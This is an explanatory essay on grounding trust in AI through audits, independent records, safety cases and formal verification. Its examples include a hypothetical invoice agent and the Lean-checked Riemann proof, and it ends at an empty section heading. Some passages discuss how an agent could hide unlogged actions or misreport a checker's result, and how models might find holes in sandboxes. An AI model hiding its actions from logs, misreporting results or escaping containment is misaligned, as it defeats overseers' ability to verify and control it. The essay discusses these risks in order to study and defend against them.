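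1. M is *trustworthy to C* if it is capable of keeping C.
2. H *trusts M to C* if H believes that M is trustworthy to C and accepts being vulnerable to what M does.
3. H *distrusts M to C* if H believes that M is not trustworthy to C and for that reason does not accept the vulnerability.
4. H's trust is *warranted* if M's trustworthiness causes it, so that changing M's ability to keep C could change H's trust.

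The fourth definition is unusual because it depends on why the manager trusts the agent. Suppose she trusts it because it has a polished screen. Companies with large budgets tend to produce both good screens and good models, but the screen doesn't make the payments correct. If someone made the model worse and left the screen alone, she would trust the agent as much as before. Her trust is therefore unwarranted, even if the agent is excellent and never fails. Well-grounded trust requires only that the agent be trustworthy, whatever her reasons for trusting it.

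Jacovi and Miller describe two ways in which trustworthiness can cause trust. *Intrinsic* trust comes from the agent's reasoning. The manager understands how the agent really decides, and its method matches her idea of how it should decide, for example by comparing the supplier's account number with the approved list before paying. A layperson who has no view about what good reasoning in that field looks like can't have intrinsic trust in even a very simple model.

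*Extrinsic* trust comes from the agent's behaviour, and amounts to trust in whoever or whatever evaluated it. Evidence from live use is realistic, but the firm can't choose which cases come up, and a year may pass without a forged invoice. A test set can include fifty forgeries, but the next real one may not look like any of them. The manager can also rely on an expert's opinion, but that depends on trust between people, and Jacovi and Miller say their definition of warranted trust doesn't apply to that.

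They also propose a test for warranted trust. Researchers measure how much someone trusts a system, change how trustworthy it is, and measure the trust again. They might handicap the system, improve it, or replace it with a stand-in that is always right. The more the trust changes, the more of it was warranted. The firm could keep the manager's screen the same but run a copy of the invoice agent that skips the payee check on one invoice in twenty, and see whether she begins to look more closely. If she doesn't, her trust depends little on whether the agent follows the payee rule.

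The test is clever but hard to carry out. Using real money could be expensive, but if the researchers use play money, the manager risks nothing, so there is no trust to measure under Jacovi and Miller's own definition. A result also covers only the fault the researchers introduced, so a manager who spots bad payees might still miss payments over the limit.

"Capable of keeping C" may also be too weak. An agent could be able to respect the limit but still exceed it when it reads in an invoice that the matter is urgent. Jacovi and Miller argue that capability is enough because an AI system has no real intent and its capabilities are well defined. That argument was easier to make about a classifier in 2020 than about an agent that can act in many ways. Simion and Kelp's condition, that a system be sufficiently *disposed* to do its task, fits the agent better.

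### Four audits of the same agent

The test applies to audits as well as managers. If an auditor would have written the same report about a broken copy of the agent, the report can't give its readers warranted trust. The faults that would change the report depend on how the auditor defined trust.

| If trust means | The auditor collects | The audit would miss |
|---|---|---|
| User confidence | Staff survey answers, and the share of the agent's proposed payments that staff accept | Any fault that staff don't notice |
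| A low failure rate | A sample of payments, compared with the invoices, and a count of the wrong ones | Rare faults, and their size: an error of 900,000 euros counts the same as one of 9 euros |
| A kept contract | The bank's record of every payment, with dated versions of the approved list and the limit | Harmful payments that break neither rule, such as paying an invoice twice |
| Verifiable expectations (ISO/IEC) | A written list of what managers, suppliers and others expect, and the records that would settle each item | Expectations that nobody wrote down or can measure |

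The first audit costs the least and gives the weakest evidence. Baltes and colleagues found software studies that treat trust as the rate at which developers accept code from an AI assistant. Some of these studies had co-authors from companies with a commercial interest in adoption. People also accept suggestions for reasons other than trust, such as time pressure, and many developers use assistants whose accuracy they distrust. In the firm, the acceptance rate might be highest in the week when the clerks are busiest and check the least.

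The failure-rate audit does look at payments, but its sample can miss rare errors. If the agent pays 40,000 invoices a year and gets 20 wrong, an auditor who draws 100 at random has about a 95 percent chance of finding no errors (0.9995^100 is roughly 0.95). The contract audit's rules are exact, so a computer can check all 40,000 payments against the list and the limit without sampling.

But the contract audit depends on how well the rules are written. If a supplier splits a bill for 18,000 euros into two invoices of 9,000, the agent may pay both. If the rules identify approved suppliers by name and not by bank account, the agent may also pay a fraudster who sends an invoice in a real supplier's name. The ISO audit should catch both problems if someone has asked the manager what she expects, since she surely expects the agent to prevent them.

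That audit also has weaknesses. It will fail a sound agent whose firm keeps poor records, and some expectations are hard to measure. For example, if small suppliers expect the agent to treat them fairly, the auditor has to choose a measure of fairness. Jacovi and Miller note that each formal measure captures a different aspect of fairness and that no solution satisfies them all.

### Auditability

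All of these audits except the first need records of what the agent did. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) defines auditability as the features of a system, and the technical and organisational processes around it, that make an audit possible. It distinguishes auditability from transparency, which is the availability of information about a system, and from explainability, which makes the system's decisions understandable to people. An auditor can compare the invoice agent's payments with the bank statement without knowing how the model works. If the firm published the model's code but kept no payment records, the agent would be more transparent but less auditable.

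Some claims are also easier to audit than others. In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao (2026) requires four things to be specified before anyone looks at the evidence: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records needed and who writes them, and a rule for deciding. "Our agent pays only approved suppliers" specifies none of them. A better version would be "Every payment the agent made in March went to an account on version 7 of the approved list, and none exceeded 10,000 euros." The bank supplies the payments, the purchasing department supplies the list with its history of changes, and the agent's log shows which invoice each payment was meant to settle.

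Zhao's decision rule has three possible verdicts. One genuine rule-breaking payment by the agent *contradicts* the claim, even if other records are missing. The records *support* the claim only if they cover every payment and each payment follows the rules. In any other case the claim is *undecidable*, and the auditor names the missing record.

The third verdict keeps auditors from guessing. If the purchasing department has lost the list's history for one week, and the agent paid a supplier that week who isn't on the list now, it would be a mistake to report a violation, because the supplier may have been on the list then. If the bank shows four payments on a day when the agent logged three, the agent may have made the fourth, or a clerk with the same login may have. The shared login also matters because a note on accountability in ISO's vocabulary requires that people can trace a system's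 actions uniquely to it.

Zhao also proves that an agent's own log can never support a claim of this kind. Suppose an agent makes three proper payments in March and logs them. Now suppose it also sends a fourth to an unapproved account and doesn't log it. The log is the same in both cases, so any rule that uses only the log must give the same verdict. "Supported" would be wrong if the agent made the fourth payment, and "contradicted" would be wrong if it didn't, so the verdict must be "undecidable". Making the log tamper-evident would expose later edits, but not a payment that was never logged.

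The remedy is a second record that the agent doesn't write and can't avoid. The invoice agent is an easy case because the bank already keeps one. Many other agent actions leave no trace outside the agent's own logs. Even the bank's record covers only the accounts the auditor knows about, so the audit would miss any payments the agent made with an unknown company card.

Approvals also need an independent record. In Zhao's worked example, which uses records invented for teaching, a firm says that a person approves every email its agent sends outside the firm. One email reached a press address after someone apparently clicked "confirm" in the agent's chat window, but the server that issues permissions had no approval for it. Under the firm's policy, that one email contradicts the claim. The invoice agent could have a similar gap. If it can add suppliers to the approved list, the rule against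 paying unapproved suppliers would give no protection, even though the agent would never break it.

### Article 12 of the AI Act

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be capable of logging events automatically throughout their lifetime. Zhao points out that the article doesn't specify which records would settle a given claim or who should write them. An agent that writes its own log might therefore satisfy Article 12 even if an auditor can't confirm that the log is complete.

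The duty will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, education and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products that Annex I covers. These dates come from the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that the European Parliament adopted in June 2026. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the law professor Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026) calls the changes more cosmetic than real and thinks the EU has only given itself more time.

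Article 14, which applies from the same dates, requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to understand its limits and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily. A log of a clerk clicking "approve" four hundred times in an afternoon is not evidence that the clerk could do either, and may suggest that the clerk could not.

The invoice agent probably falls outside both articles, because paying suppliers isn't among the high-risk uses that Verma and colleagues describe. If so, the firm would keep these records only for its own reasons or because an auditor or customer insisted.

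### Safety cases

Records can establish whether the agent kept its rules in March, but showing that it is safe to leave running in April also takes an argument. Ross and colleagues rank three grounds for confidence in a system. The weakest is assertion, in which they include proof of compliance, warning that compliance alone is a form of "veneer security". Testing and analysis are stronger, though tests can reveal faults without showing that none remain. Structured reasoning is the strongest, though it still relies on expert judgement. It usually takes the form of an assurance case, called a safety case when the claim concerns safety.

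Such a case has a claim, evidence, and an argument that connects the two and states its assumptions. For the invoice agent it might go like this:

- **Claim:** if the agent goes wrong, the firm will lose no more than 50,000 euros before somebody notices.
- **Argument:** the bank refuses any transfer by the agent that would take the day's total above 50,000 euros, and an accountant compares the bank statement with the invoices at nine every morning. This assumes that the agent can't use another account or change the bank's limit.
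- **Evidence:** the bank's written settings, a record of test transfers that it refused, and the accountant's signed daily sheets.

The claim is about losses, not just whether the agent follows its two rules. Ross and colleagues advise this because a case that only restates the requirements assumes they were right. None of the evidence concerns the model's reasoning, so the firm could replace the model and keep the argument.

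The argument has a mistake, though. The bank's limit resets at midnight, so an agent that goes wrong just after Monday's check could spend 50,000 euros that day and another 50,000 early on Tuesday, before the accountant arrives. The evidence is all genuine, but the figure should be 100,000. A reviewer can find this error because the argument is written down, and probably wouldn't find it in a folder of test results.

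OpenAI has begun to apply the method to its own models. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before continuing any of the most advanced runs of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. The company called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admitted that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power would be hard, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. One safeguard such a case could cite is keeping models in sandboxes, or isolated computing environments, during research, which OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described in November.

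Like the bank's limit on the invoice agent, a sandbox is meant to contain the damage whatever the model does. But a training run may make the model better at finding holes in its sandbox, whereas a cleverer invoice agent would find the bank's limit just as hard to get around. So the sandbox holding last month is weaker evidence that it will hold next month. OpenAI also writes the case and produces much of the evidence itself, so how far it should persuade anyone else depends on how much access outside reviewers have and how independent they are.

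## Checking an AI-written proof: the Riemann hypothesis

Outsiders can sometimes do all the checking of a mathematical proof themselves, unlike with most safety cases. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. He had found the proof with the company's model Claude. By the next afternoon, the maintainers of the software for checking such proofs had certified it without having to trust Claude, Alpöge or Anthropic.

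### Finding and checking

Checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. In *A Tale of Two Sieves* (1996), the mathematician Carl Pomerance recalls a school contest that gave him five minutes to factor 8,051. The obvious method is to try dividing by each prime in turn (2, 3, 5, 7 and so on), but the first that works is 83, the twenty-third. Pomerance spent a couple of minutes looking for something cleverer, started dividing too late, and missed the problem. The trick was to notice that 8,051 is 8,100 − 49, or 90² − 7², which equals (90 − 7) × (90 + 7), or 83 × 97. Anyone can confirm that answer with a single multiplication, whether it came from a brilliant pupil or one who copied it.

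Proofs written in prose are much harder to check. A referee has to follow the argument, fill in the steps the author left out and look up the results it uses. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* notes that this can take years. Mathematicians can't check everything they build on, so they tend to rely on authors they know and journals they trust. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* calls this a "trust bottleneck".

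Claimed proofs of the Riemann hypothesis appear every year and almost all are wrong, as Maier (2026) points out in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, so reputation would not have shown whether this one was correct. No referee could have read it. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, so Alpöge released the proof only as computer code.

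### Lean and its kernel

The code is in Lean, a programming language in which people can also write proofs. Lean expands whatever the author typed into a complete argument. In Quanta Magazine's *The Joy of Why* (2022), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard describes this as translating the proof "right down to the bare-bones axioms of mathematics". A much smaller program, the kernel, then checks every step against fixed rules, which are the same whoever wrote the proof. If the proof has already established A, and also that A implies B, the kernel will accept B as the next step but reject C.

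The kernel's size matters because mistakes elsewhere in Lean should do no harm. The part of Lean that expands the proof is complicated, but if it produces a bad step, the kernel should reject it. People therefore have to trust the kernel, but not any of the 17 million lines of Alpöge's proof. Although the kernel is part of the trusted base, it is short enough for experts to study and for other programmers to write their own versions. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) counts 36 such checkers in the Lean Kernel Arena, a public collection.

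### Does the formal statement mean the Riemann hypothesis?

Eight days before Alpöge's announcement, Buzzard had published four questions that people should ask about AI-generated Lean code, in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Their joint statement of 21 November, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified that the proof passed on all four. (Mathlib is Lean's main library of mathematics, which human experts review.)

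The first question is whether the formal statement means what people think it means. The kernel checks a proof against the statement somebody typed, which may not be the one they meant. Buzzard gives a plausible version of Fermat's Last Theorem, in which aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b, c and n are natural numbers and n is at least 3. But Lean counts zero as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. That mistake would at least be noticed when nobody could prove the theorem. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous, because the kernel will accept the proof.

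The formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis is short. It concerns the zeta function, written ζ, which takes a complex number s and gives another. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and Riemann conjectured in 1859 that all its other zeros have real part 1/2. In ordinary notation, Mathlib's version is:

> For every complex number s, if ζ(s) = 0, and s is not −2(n + 1) for any natural number n, and s ≠ 1, then Re(s) = 1/2.

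The formula has n + 1 because n can be zero and the first exception is −2. The condition s ≠ 1 is there because ζ is undefined at 1 in ordinary mathematics, but a function in Lean must return a value for every input.

A number theorist can read that sentence in a minute. Confirming that Mathlib's ζ is the real zeta function takes longer, but experts had done this before there was any proof to check. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had already described the definitions and the formal statement, so nobody could have adjusted the statement to suit Alpöge's proof.

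Other theorems are much worse in this respect. On Xena, Buzzard describes a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, another famous problem, that needs over 10,000 lines of definitions beyond those in Mathlib. The classification of finite simple groups lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups, and the company Axiom announced a computer-checked proof of it in October. Its statement relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases on the list. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's code proves it. The proof is decent evidence that no group is missing, because the theorem would be false if the list left one out. It is weaker evidence that no definition is too broad, since the theorem could then be true but weaker than intended.

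A paper and its code may also be about different theorems. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October, and Buzzard counted 290 results with Lean code. In about 38 of these, the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI never claimed that the code proved more than this, but a reader who saw that the paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed it did.

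### Does the code compile, and what does it prove?

Lean checks a library's proofs as it compiles them, so the code isn't evidence for a theorem until somebody has compiled it. Compiling can be difficult in practice. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its earlier 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory. He told the company that he couldn't make any claims about the proof until he had seen it compile, and Anthropic gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. A check run on a machine supplied by the company making the claim is slightly weaker evidence than one run on the checker's own machine.

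Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's library within a day. Andrew Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reported that all 175,187 of the library's modules (separate files) compiled without an error. Michael Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, got the same result on servers at the University of Waterloo.

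A library can compile without proving the Riemann hypothesis. Its author could give the name "RiemannHypothesis" to an easier claim or add the hypothesis as an axiom. To rule out the first possibility, Lean users wrote a separate file that states the hypothesis and imports only Mathlib. Two programs then confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched that statement exactly. Sutherland also compared 8,322 Mathlib files byte for byte with the official copies, which ruled out a change to the definition of ζ.

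The second trick would have shown up in the list of axioms. Alpöge's theorem depends only on Lean's three standard ones, which most of Mathlib also uses. Roughly, the axioms are that two statements are equal if they imply each other, that one can pick an element from anything that isn't empty, and that things grouped together as equivalent become equal.

### Is the proof valid?

For the last question, people exported the complete proof to a single file of about 62 gigabytes. The file contains the steps of the proof but no program that could run, so malicious code in the original library could not have interfered with the checkers. Sutherland's page records these results from the day of the announcement:

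| Checker | What it is | Result |
|---|---|---|
| leanchecker | Lean's official kernel, run again on each compiled module | Accepted all 175,187 |
| nanoda | An independent kernel, written in the language Rust | Accepted the export in about 28 minutes on 80 processor threads |
| con-leche | A kernel with a proof of its own correctness | Accepted all 1,468,418 declarations (definitions, theorems and the like) in 3 minutes 15 seconds on 64 threads |
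| lean4lean | A kernel written in Lean | Accepted all 175,187 modules, five of them only after Sutherland raised a limit on the number of steps |

When Sutherland updated the page that night, the official kernel had not finished checking the exported file, and an older release of con-leche could not process one kind of definition that the proof uses. By the next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities had reported that the official kernel had checked the file too.

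On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a rewritten proof of about 76,000 lines. Rubinstein ran six kernels on it, and all accepted it. If the original had passed only because something in it happened to trigger a bug, such a drastic rewrite would probably have removed the trigger.

Sutherland and Rubinstein both ran their checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, so Claude helped with the checking as well as the proof. This would be a real weakness if theirs had been the only runs, because an agent could misreport a kernel's result. But dozens of other people had also produced the same export file, and Sutherland published the logs, the commands and a fingerprint of each file. Anyone with roughly 100 gigabytes of memory and 70 gigabytes of disk can repeat the main check without compiling anything.

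This is warranted trust in Jacovi and Miller's sense. If somebody replaced one step with a false one, the kernels would reject the proof, regardless of Alpöge's reputation or Anthropic's publicity.

### When kernels are wrong

The kernels are programs too, and in 2026 people found several bugs in them, often with the help of AI. The best known came to light in July, when Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you always reach 1. Kumar had produced the disproof with AI assistance, and Lean's kernel accepted it even though it was invalid.

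Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura (2026), explained in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* how the disproof worked. When the kernel processed a certain complicated kind of data type, it dropped some of the type's parameters before checking them. The disproof hid a meaningless expression in those parameters, from which one could derive anything. Lean's developers pushed a fix an hour after receiving the report. The same file also passed a week-old version of nanoda, the main independent checker, because of an unrelated bug. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, but he can't rule out that the AI model had seen a public report of the nanoda bug.

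Lawrence Paulson, who has worked for decades on proof assistants, including Lean's rival Isabelle, discussed this bug in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026). He knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that got past a proof assistant's own kernel. He also thinks Lean's kernel contains too much. Isabelle constructs complicated data types outside its kernel from a few basic principles, so a mistake in the construction can't produce a contradiction. Lean builds them into its kernel, where this bug was.

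Two days later, de Moura partly answered Paulson's first point. He reported that Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had used an AI specialised in cybersecurity to find more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda caught all of them. Paulson's second point still looks right, and Lean's developers are now working on simpler kernels.

In September, *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, showed that Lean would also accept a nonsensical proof because of a fault in a low-level routine for cutting up text, rather than an error in the kernel's logic. The fault affected every stable version of Lean up to and including 4.33.1, the version Sutherland used to compile Alpöge's library. A clean compile was therefore not enough by itself to show that the proof was valid. The run with nanoda mattered because nanoda is written in a different language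 and doesn't use that routine.

### Checkers with proofs of their own

Lean's developers have responded to these bugs with checkers that are proven correct. The first, con-leche, comes with a proof that it cannot accept a false theorem, provided that set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, is consistent. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, because a consistent system as strong as Lean cannot prove its own consistency. A contradiction in set theory would undermine much of mathematics, not only a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

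*Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that Claude wrote con-leche and proved it correct, under Joachim Breitner's close supervision. So Claude wrote one of the programs that checked its Riemann proof. This would be circular if the checking relied only on con-leche, but Lean's official kernel checked the proof that con-leche is correct, and nanoda accepted the Riemann proof separately.

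A correct design can still fail if the compiler that turns it into a working program has a bug, so Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust and then proved that the translation, called con-ron, follows the same method. The two programs use different compilers, which are unlikely to have the same bug. A faulty processor could also give a wrong answer, but dozens of unrelated machines are very unlikely to give the same wrong answer.

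How differently checkers are built matters more than how many there are. If three checkers each had an independent one in a hundred chance of accepting a given false proof, the chance that all three would accept it would be one in a million. But the chances aren't independent, because some checkers share methods and bugs. The checker lean4lean reuses part of the official kernel's method, including the Collatz bug, and con-ron is a deliberate copy of con-leche. Someone looking for bugs can also target several checkers at once, as in the Collatz file. Breitner says he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless explicitly asked to.

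After all these checks, people only have to judge that Mathlib's sentence means the Riemann hypothesis, and trust that set theory is consistent and that several differently built checkers did not all fail on the same file. These assumptions are much easier to believe than the claim that 17 million lines from a language model contain no mistake. People who don't run a checker themselves can choose among reports from many people who did, most of whom have no connection with Anthropic.

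### What the proof shows about Claude

The Riemann hypothesis is proved, but that doesn't show that Claude is trustworthy, even in mathematics. The kernels checked the finished library, not the attempts that came before it. Similarly, checking that 83 × 97 = 8,051 doesn't show whether a pupil found the factors immediately or after guessing twenty wrong pairs. Torres cites a Quanta report that Alpöge spent months repeatedly working with Claude and guiding it. A checker lets people safely use a source that is often wrong, because they can discard whatever fails.

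Errors get through when proofs aren't formally checked. Three of the papers in OpenAI's October release have since been retracted because of a sign error, and none of the three came with Lean code.

Lean also can't check whether an explanation is good. Rubinstein is preparing a guide to the proof for human readers, with help from Claude and two other AI systems. The draft of 22 November had 265 pages and still depended on thirteen hypotheses that it didn't prove outright. To know whether the guide describes the Lean proof faithfully, a reader has to study both or trust Rubinstein.

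De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a proof ought to give people insight, which 17 million lines of code do not. That is a reasonable complaint about what mathematicians want from a proof, but no reason to doubt the theorem. It does show how narrow the task was, since Alpöge and Claude had to produce something the kernel would accept as a proof of one fixed sentence. When a doctor asks Claude to summarise a patient's records, there is no such sentence to prove. The doctor can reread the records, which takes most of the time the summary was meant to save, or rely on Claude's past performance. Computer programs fall in between, because people can state exactly what some of them must do.

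## Proofs about software and trained networks: 123 libraries and a collision-avoidance system

A proof about a program can cover every run of it, including future ones. That is closer to what the user of an AI system wants than a check of one finished document, such as Lean's verdict on the Riemann hypothesis. Engineers have long had such proofs for a few pieces of ordinary software, and AI has recently made them far easier to produce. Proving things about trained networks is much harder.

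### From tests to proofs

Suppose a program copies incoming messages into a 256-byte block of memory. If it keeps writing when a message is longer than that, it overwrites whatever comes next in memory. This mistake is called a buffer overflow, and attackers have exploited it for decades. A tester can send the program a million messages and see whether it crashes. A prover examines the instruction that does the writing. If the program rejects messages longer than 256 bytes, counts positions from 0, and writes only while the position is less than the message's length, then it never writes past position 255. This argument doesn't depend on the message's contents, so it holds for every message.

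A real program needs thousands of these arguments, and they have to fit together. The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that decides which programs may use which memory and devices. (It is unrelated to the proof-checking kernels in Lean.) Its developers finished the first full proof in 2009, showing that its C code does what an abstract description of the kernel requires. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that the work took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C, or about 23 lines of proof per line of code.

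The work has continued since, because each new feature or processor type needs more proof. Proofcraft (2026), the company that maintains the proofs, announced in August that seL4 enforces confidentiality on AArch64, the 64-bit ARM design. Confidentiality here means that one application can't learn another's information without authorisation. Until this year, the confidentiality proofs required developers to fix in advance how much processor time each group of applications would get for as long as the system ran. This made the guarantee hard to use, so Proofcraft changed the kernel to allow several schedules and proved the new version correct.

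These proofs assume that the processor works as its manual describes. In 2018 researchers disclosed Meltdown, a flaw that let ordinary programs read protected memory on many Intel processors. No proof about a kernel's C code could have ruled it out, because the fault was in the chip. The confidentiality proof also leaves out timing, so one application's running time might still reveal information to another.

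### The 123 libraries

Most of those 20 person-years went into writing proofs, a task well suited to a language model. Kleppmann pointed out in *Prediction* (2025) that it does no harm if the model writes nonsense, because a proof checker will reject it and the model can try again. Ten months later, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) that, in a few weeks, Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

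The libraries all belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that runs fuzz tests on open-source software. A fuzz test feeds a library huge numbers of odd inputs and watches for crashes. Anthropic and Theorem turned these tests into theorems by replacing "for every input we tried" with "for every input up to a certain size". According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the property for each test program is roughly this:

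> For every input smaller than 64 MB, the compiled program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion.

The number of possible inputs below that limit has more than 150 million digits, so testing could never cover them all. The proof checker Rocq, which does the same job here as Lean's kernel, accepted the proofs. They are very long. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, gives about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files. For those libraries, the proof covers only the repaired code and does not apply to old versions still in use.

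The property is valuable but narrow. A library that reads "3/4" as 4 March when the writer meant 3 April doesn't crash, so it passes. Each proof also covers only the functions that its fuzz test calls, so a product that uses the same library through other functions gets no guarantee.

The proofs concern single-threaded programs, each packed into one file, on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. RISC-V is a fairly simple design, and *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) quotes Anthropic's admission that most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors instead. They also usually use glibc, the standard C library on most Linux machines, while the proofs use a simpler one called musl. The musl routine that compares two pieces of text takes 14 instructions on RISC-V, while the glibc routine that Leip's team had to deal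 with takes 316.

That team has now proved a security property of a complete x86 program that uses glibc. Their proof assumes that the processor is the exact model in their development machine and that nothing outside interferes with the program. It also allows the program to crash while glibc is starting up, before the main part begins. The team states this exception, so readers can decide whether it matters.

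### What each proof assumes

Both projects worked on compiled code, the instructions that the processor runs. This removes the compiler, which may have its own bugs, from the trusted base.

Google DeepMind used the same approach on libsignal, the main code library of the messaging app Signal. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of AI agents that wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean proof. The proven properties go well beyond not crashing and include forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals a user's current keys still can't read earlier messages. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) adds that the proofs cover a test program for one-to-one messaging, not the whole library.

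| | seL4 | The 123 libraries | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | The processor follows its manual | A RISC-V processor behaves like the model | An AArch64 processor behaves like the model |
| Compiler | Trusted, except where a further proof covers the compiled kernel | Not trusted | Not trusted |
| Other software | Start-up code and some hand-written assembly code are correct | Linux behaves as modelled, and nothing runs in parallel | The real app uses the library as the test program does |
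| Specification | The abstract description says what a kernel should do | "Doesn't crash" is the property users need | The formal definitions of secrecy match what users mean by it |

Somebody has to read the specifications and processor model, which total about 26,000 lines, but not the 6.5 million lines about Signal that rest on them. That is a great improvement, though 26,000 lines is still a lot to search for a subtle mistake. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, considers the remaining trusted base "huge" and wants people to stop using the phrase "formally verified software" and instead say which properties of which program were verified. He notes that people used to assume the properties were worthwhile because researchers staked their reputations on them, and that other experts reviewed the best-known proofs extensively. He guesses that AI has since multiplied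 the amount of "formally verified" software a thousandfold, which makes that kind of checking much harder to keep up. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, make a similar point from inside a verification company, where choosing the model and the specification is now the slow part of the job.

People can't prove that a specification is the right one, but they can test it. In the same project, Claude wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language and proved that it followed a formal description of how Python behaves. Confidence in this proof comes partly from statistics, because the team tested the description by running more than 1.7 million random programs through both the new interpreter and the standard one. OpenNET reports that the results agreed 99.95 percent of the time, which leaves roughly 850 programs, and that the differences were known edge cases.

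### An aircraft network with 300 units

A trained network's behaviour comes from its weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the outputs are good. Someone who wants to prove something about the network has to work through the arithmetic, because no programmer wrote code that explains why it does what it does.

The classic case is ACAS Xu, a system that tells a drone which way to turn to avoid another aircraft. Its designers had worked out the best advice for each situation and stored it in a table of about 2 gigabytes, which was inconveniently large for an aircraft's computer. Researchers therefore trained 45 small networks to imitate the table. Each network takes five numbers: the distance and direction to the other aircraft, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five pieces of advice: a weak or strong turn to either side, or "clear of conflict", which means that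 no turn is needed. The system gives the advice with the lowest score. Each network has 300 hidden units in six layers of 50, and about 13,000 weights and other adjustable numbers.

In *Reluplex* (2017), Guy Katz and colleagues proved several properties of these networks. One of them concerns another aircraft coming straight at the drone:

> "Clear of conflict" does not get the best score if the other aircraft is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, within about 3.4 degrees of straight ahead, and flying almost directly towards the drone at a speed of at least 960 feet per second, while the drone's own speed is at least 980 feet per second.

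The property held for every network checked. The solver found inputs that violated some other properties.

### A network worked by hand

Each hidden unit in these networks adds up its weighted inputs and passes on the total if it is positive, or zero if it isn't. This rule, called a ReLU, makes the proofs possible but also makes them take a lot of computation.

Take a network with one input, x, which can be anything from −1 to 1. It has two hidden units, a = max(0, x) and b = max(0, −x), and its output is y = a + b. Can we prove that y never exceeds 1.5?

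The method that needs the least computation is interval arithmetic, which tracks only the smallest and largest value each quantity can have. Since x is between −1 and 1, a and b are each between 0 and 1. The output is therefore between 0 and 2, which is true but doesn't settle the question. But a and b can never both be 1, because a = 1 needs x = 1 and b = 1 needs x = −1. Interval arithmetic misses this because it doesn't account for the two units sharing an input.

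One remedy is to split the problem according to whether the first unit is on or off:

- **On (x is 0 or more):** a = x. Since −x is then 0 or less, b = 0. So y = x, which is at most 1.
- **Off (x is less than 0):** a = 0 and b = −x. So y = −x, which is at most 1.

The output never exceeds 1 in either case, which proves the property.

Katz's solver does something similar on a larger scale, but it searches for a counterexample. It treats the network as a set of linear equations, temporarily ignores the on/off rule for each unit, and looks for an input in the given range that breaks the property. If the values it finds violate a unit's rule, it adjusts them. If the same unit's rule keeps being violated, the solver splits the search into two cases, one with that unit on and one with it off. If the equations have no solution in any case, no counterexample exists and the property is proven.

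With 300 units there are 2³⁰⁰ combinations of on and off (about 2 × 10⁹⁰), more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The solver can finish because it splits only when it has to, and because one split often settles other units too, as in the small example. But in a bad case, each additional unit can double the work. Katz and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete, so a method that always solved it quickly would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems for which none is known.

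### What the aircraft proof leaves out

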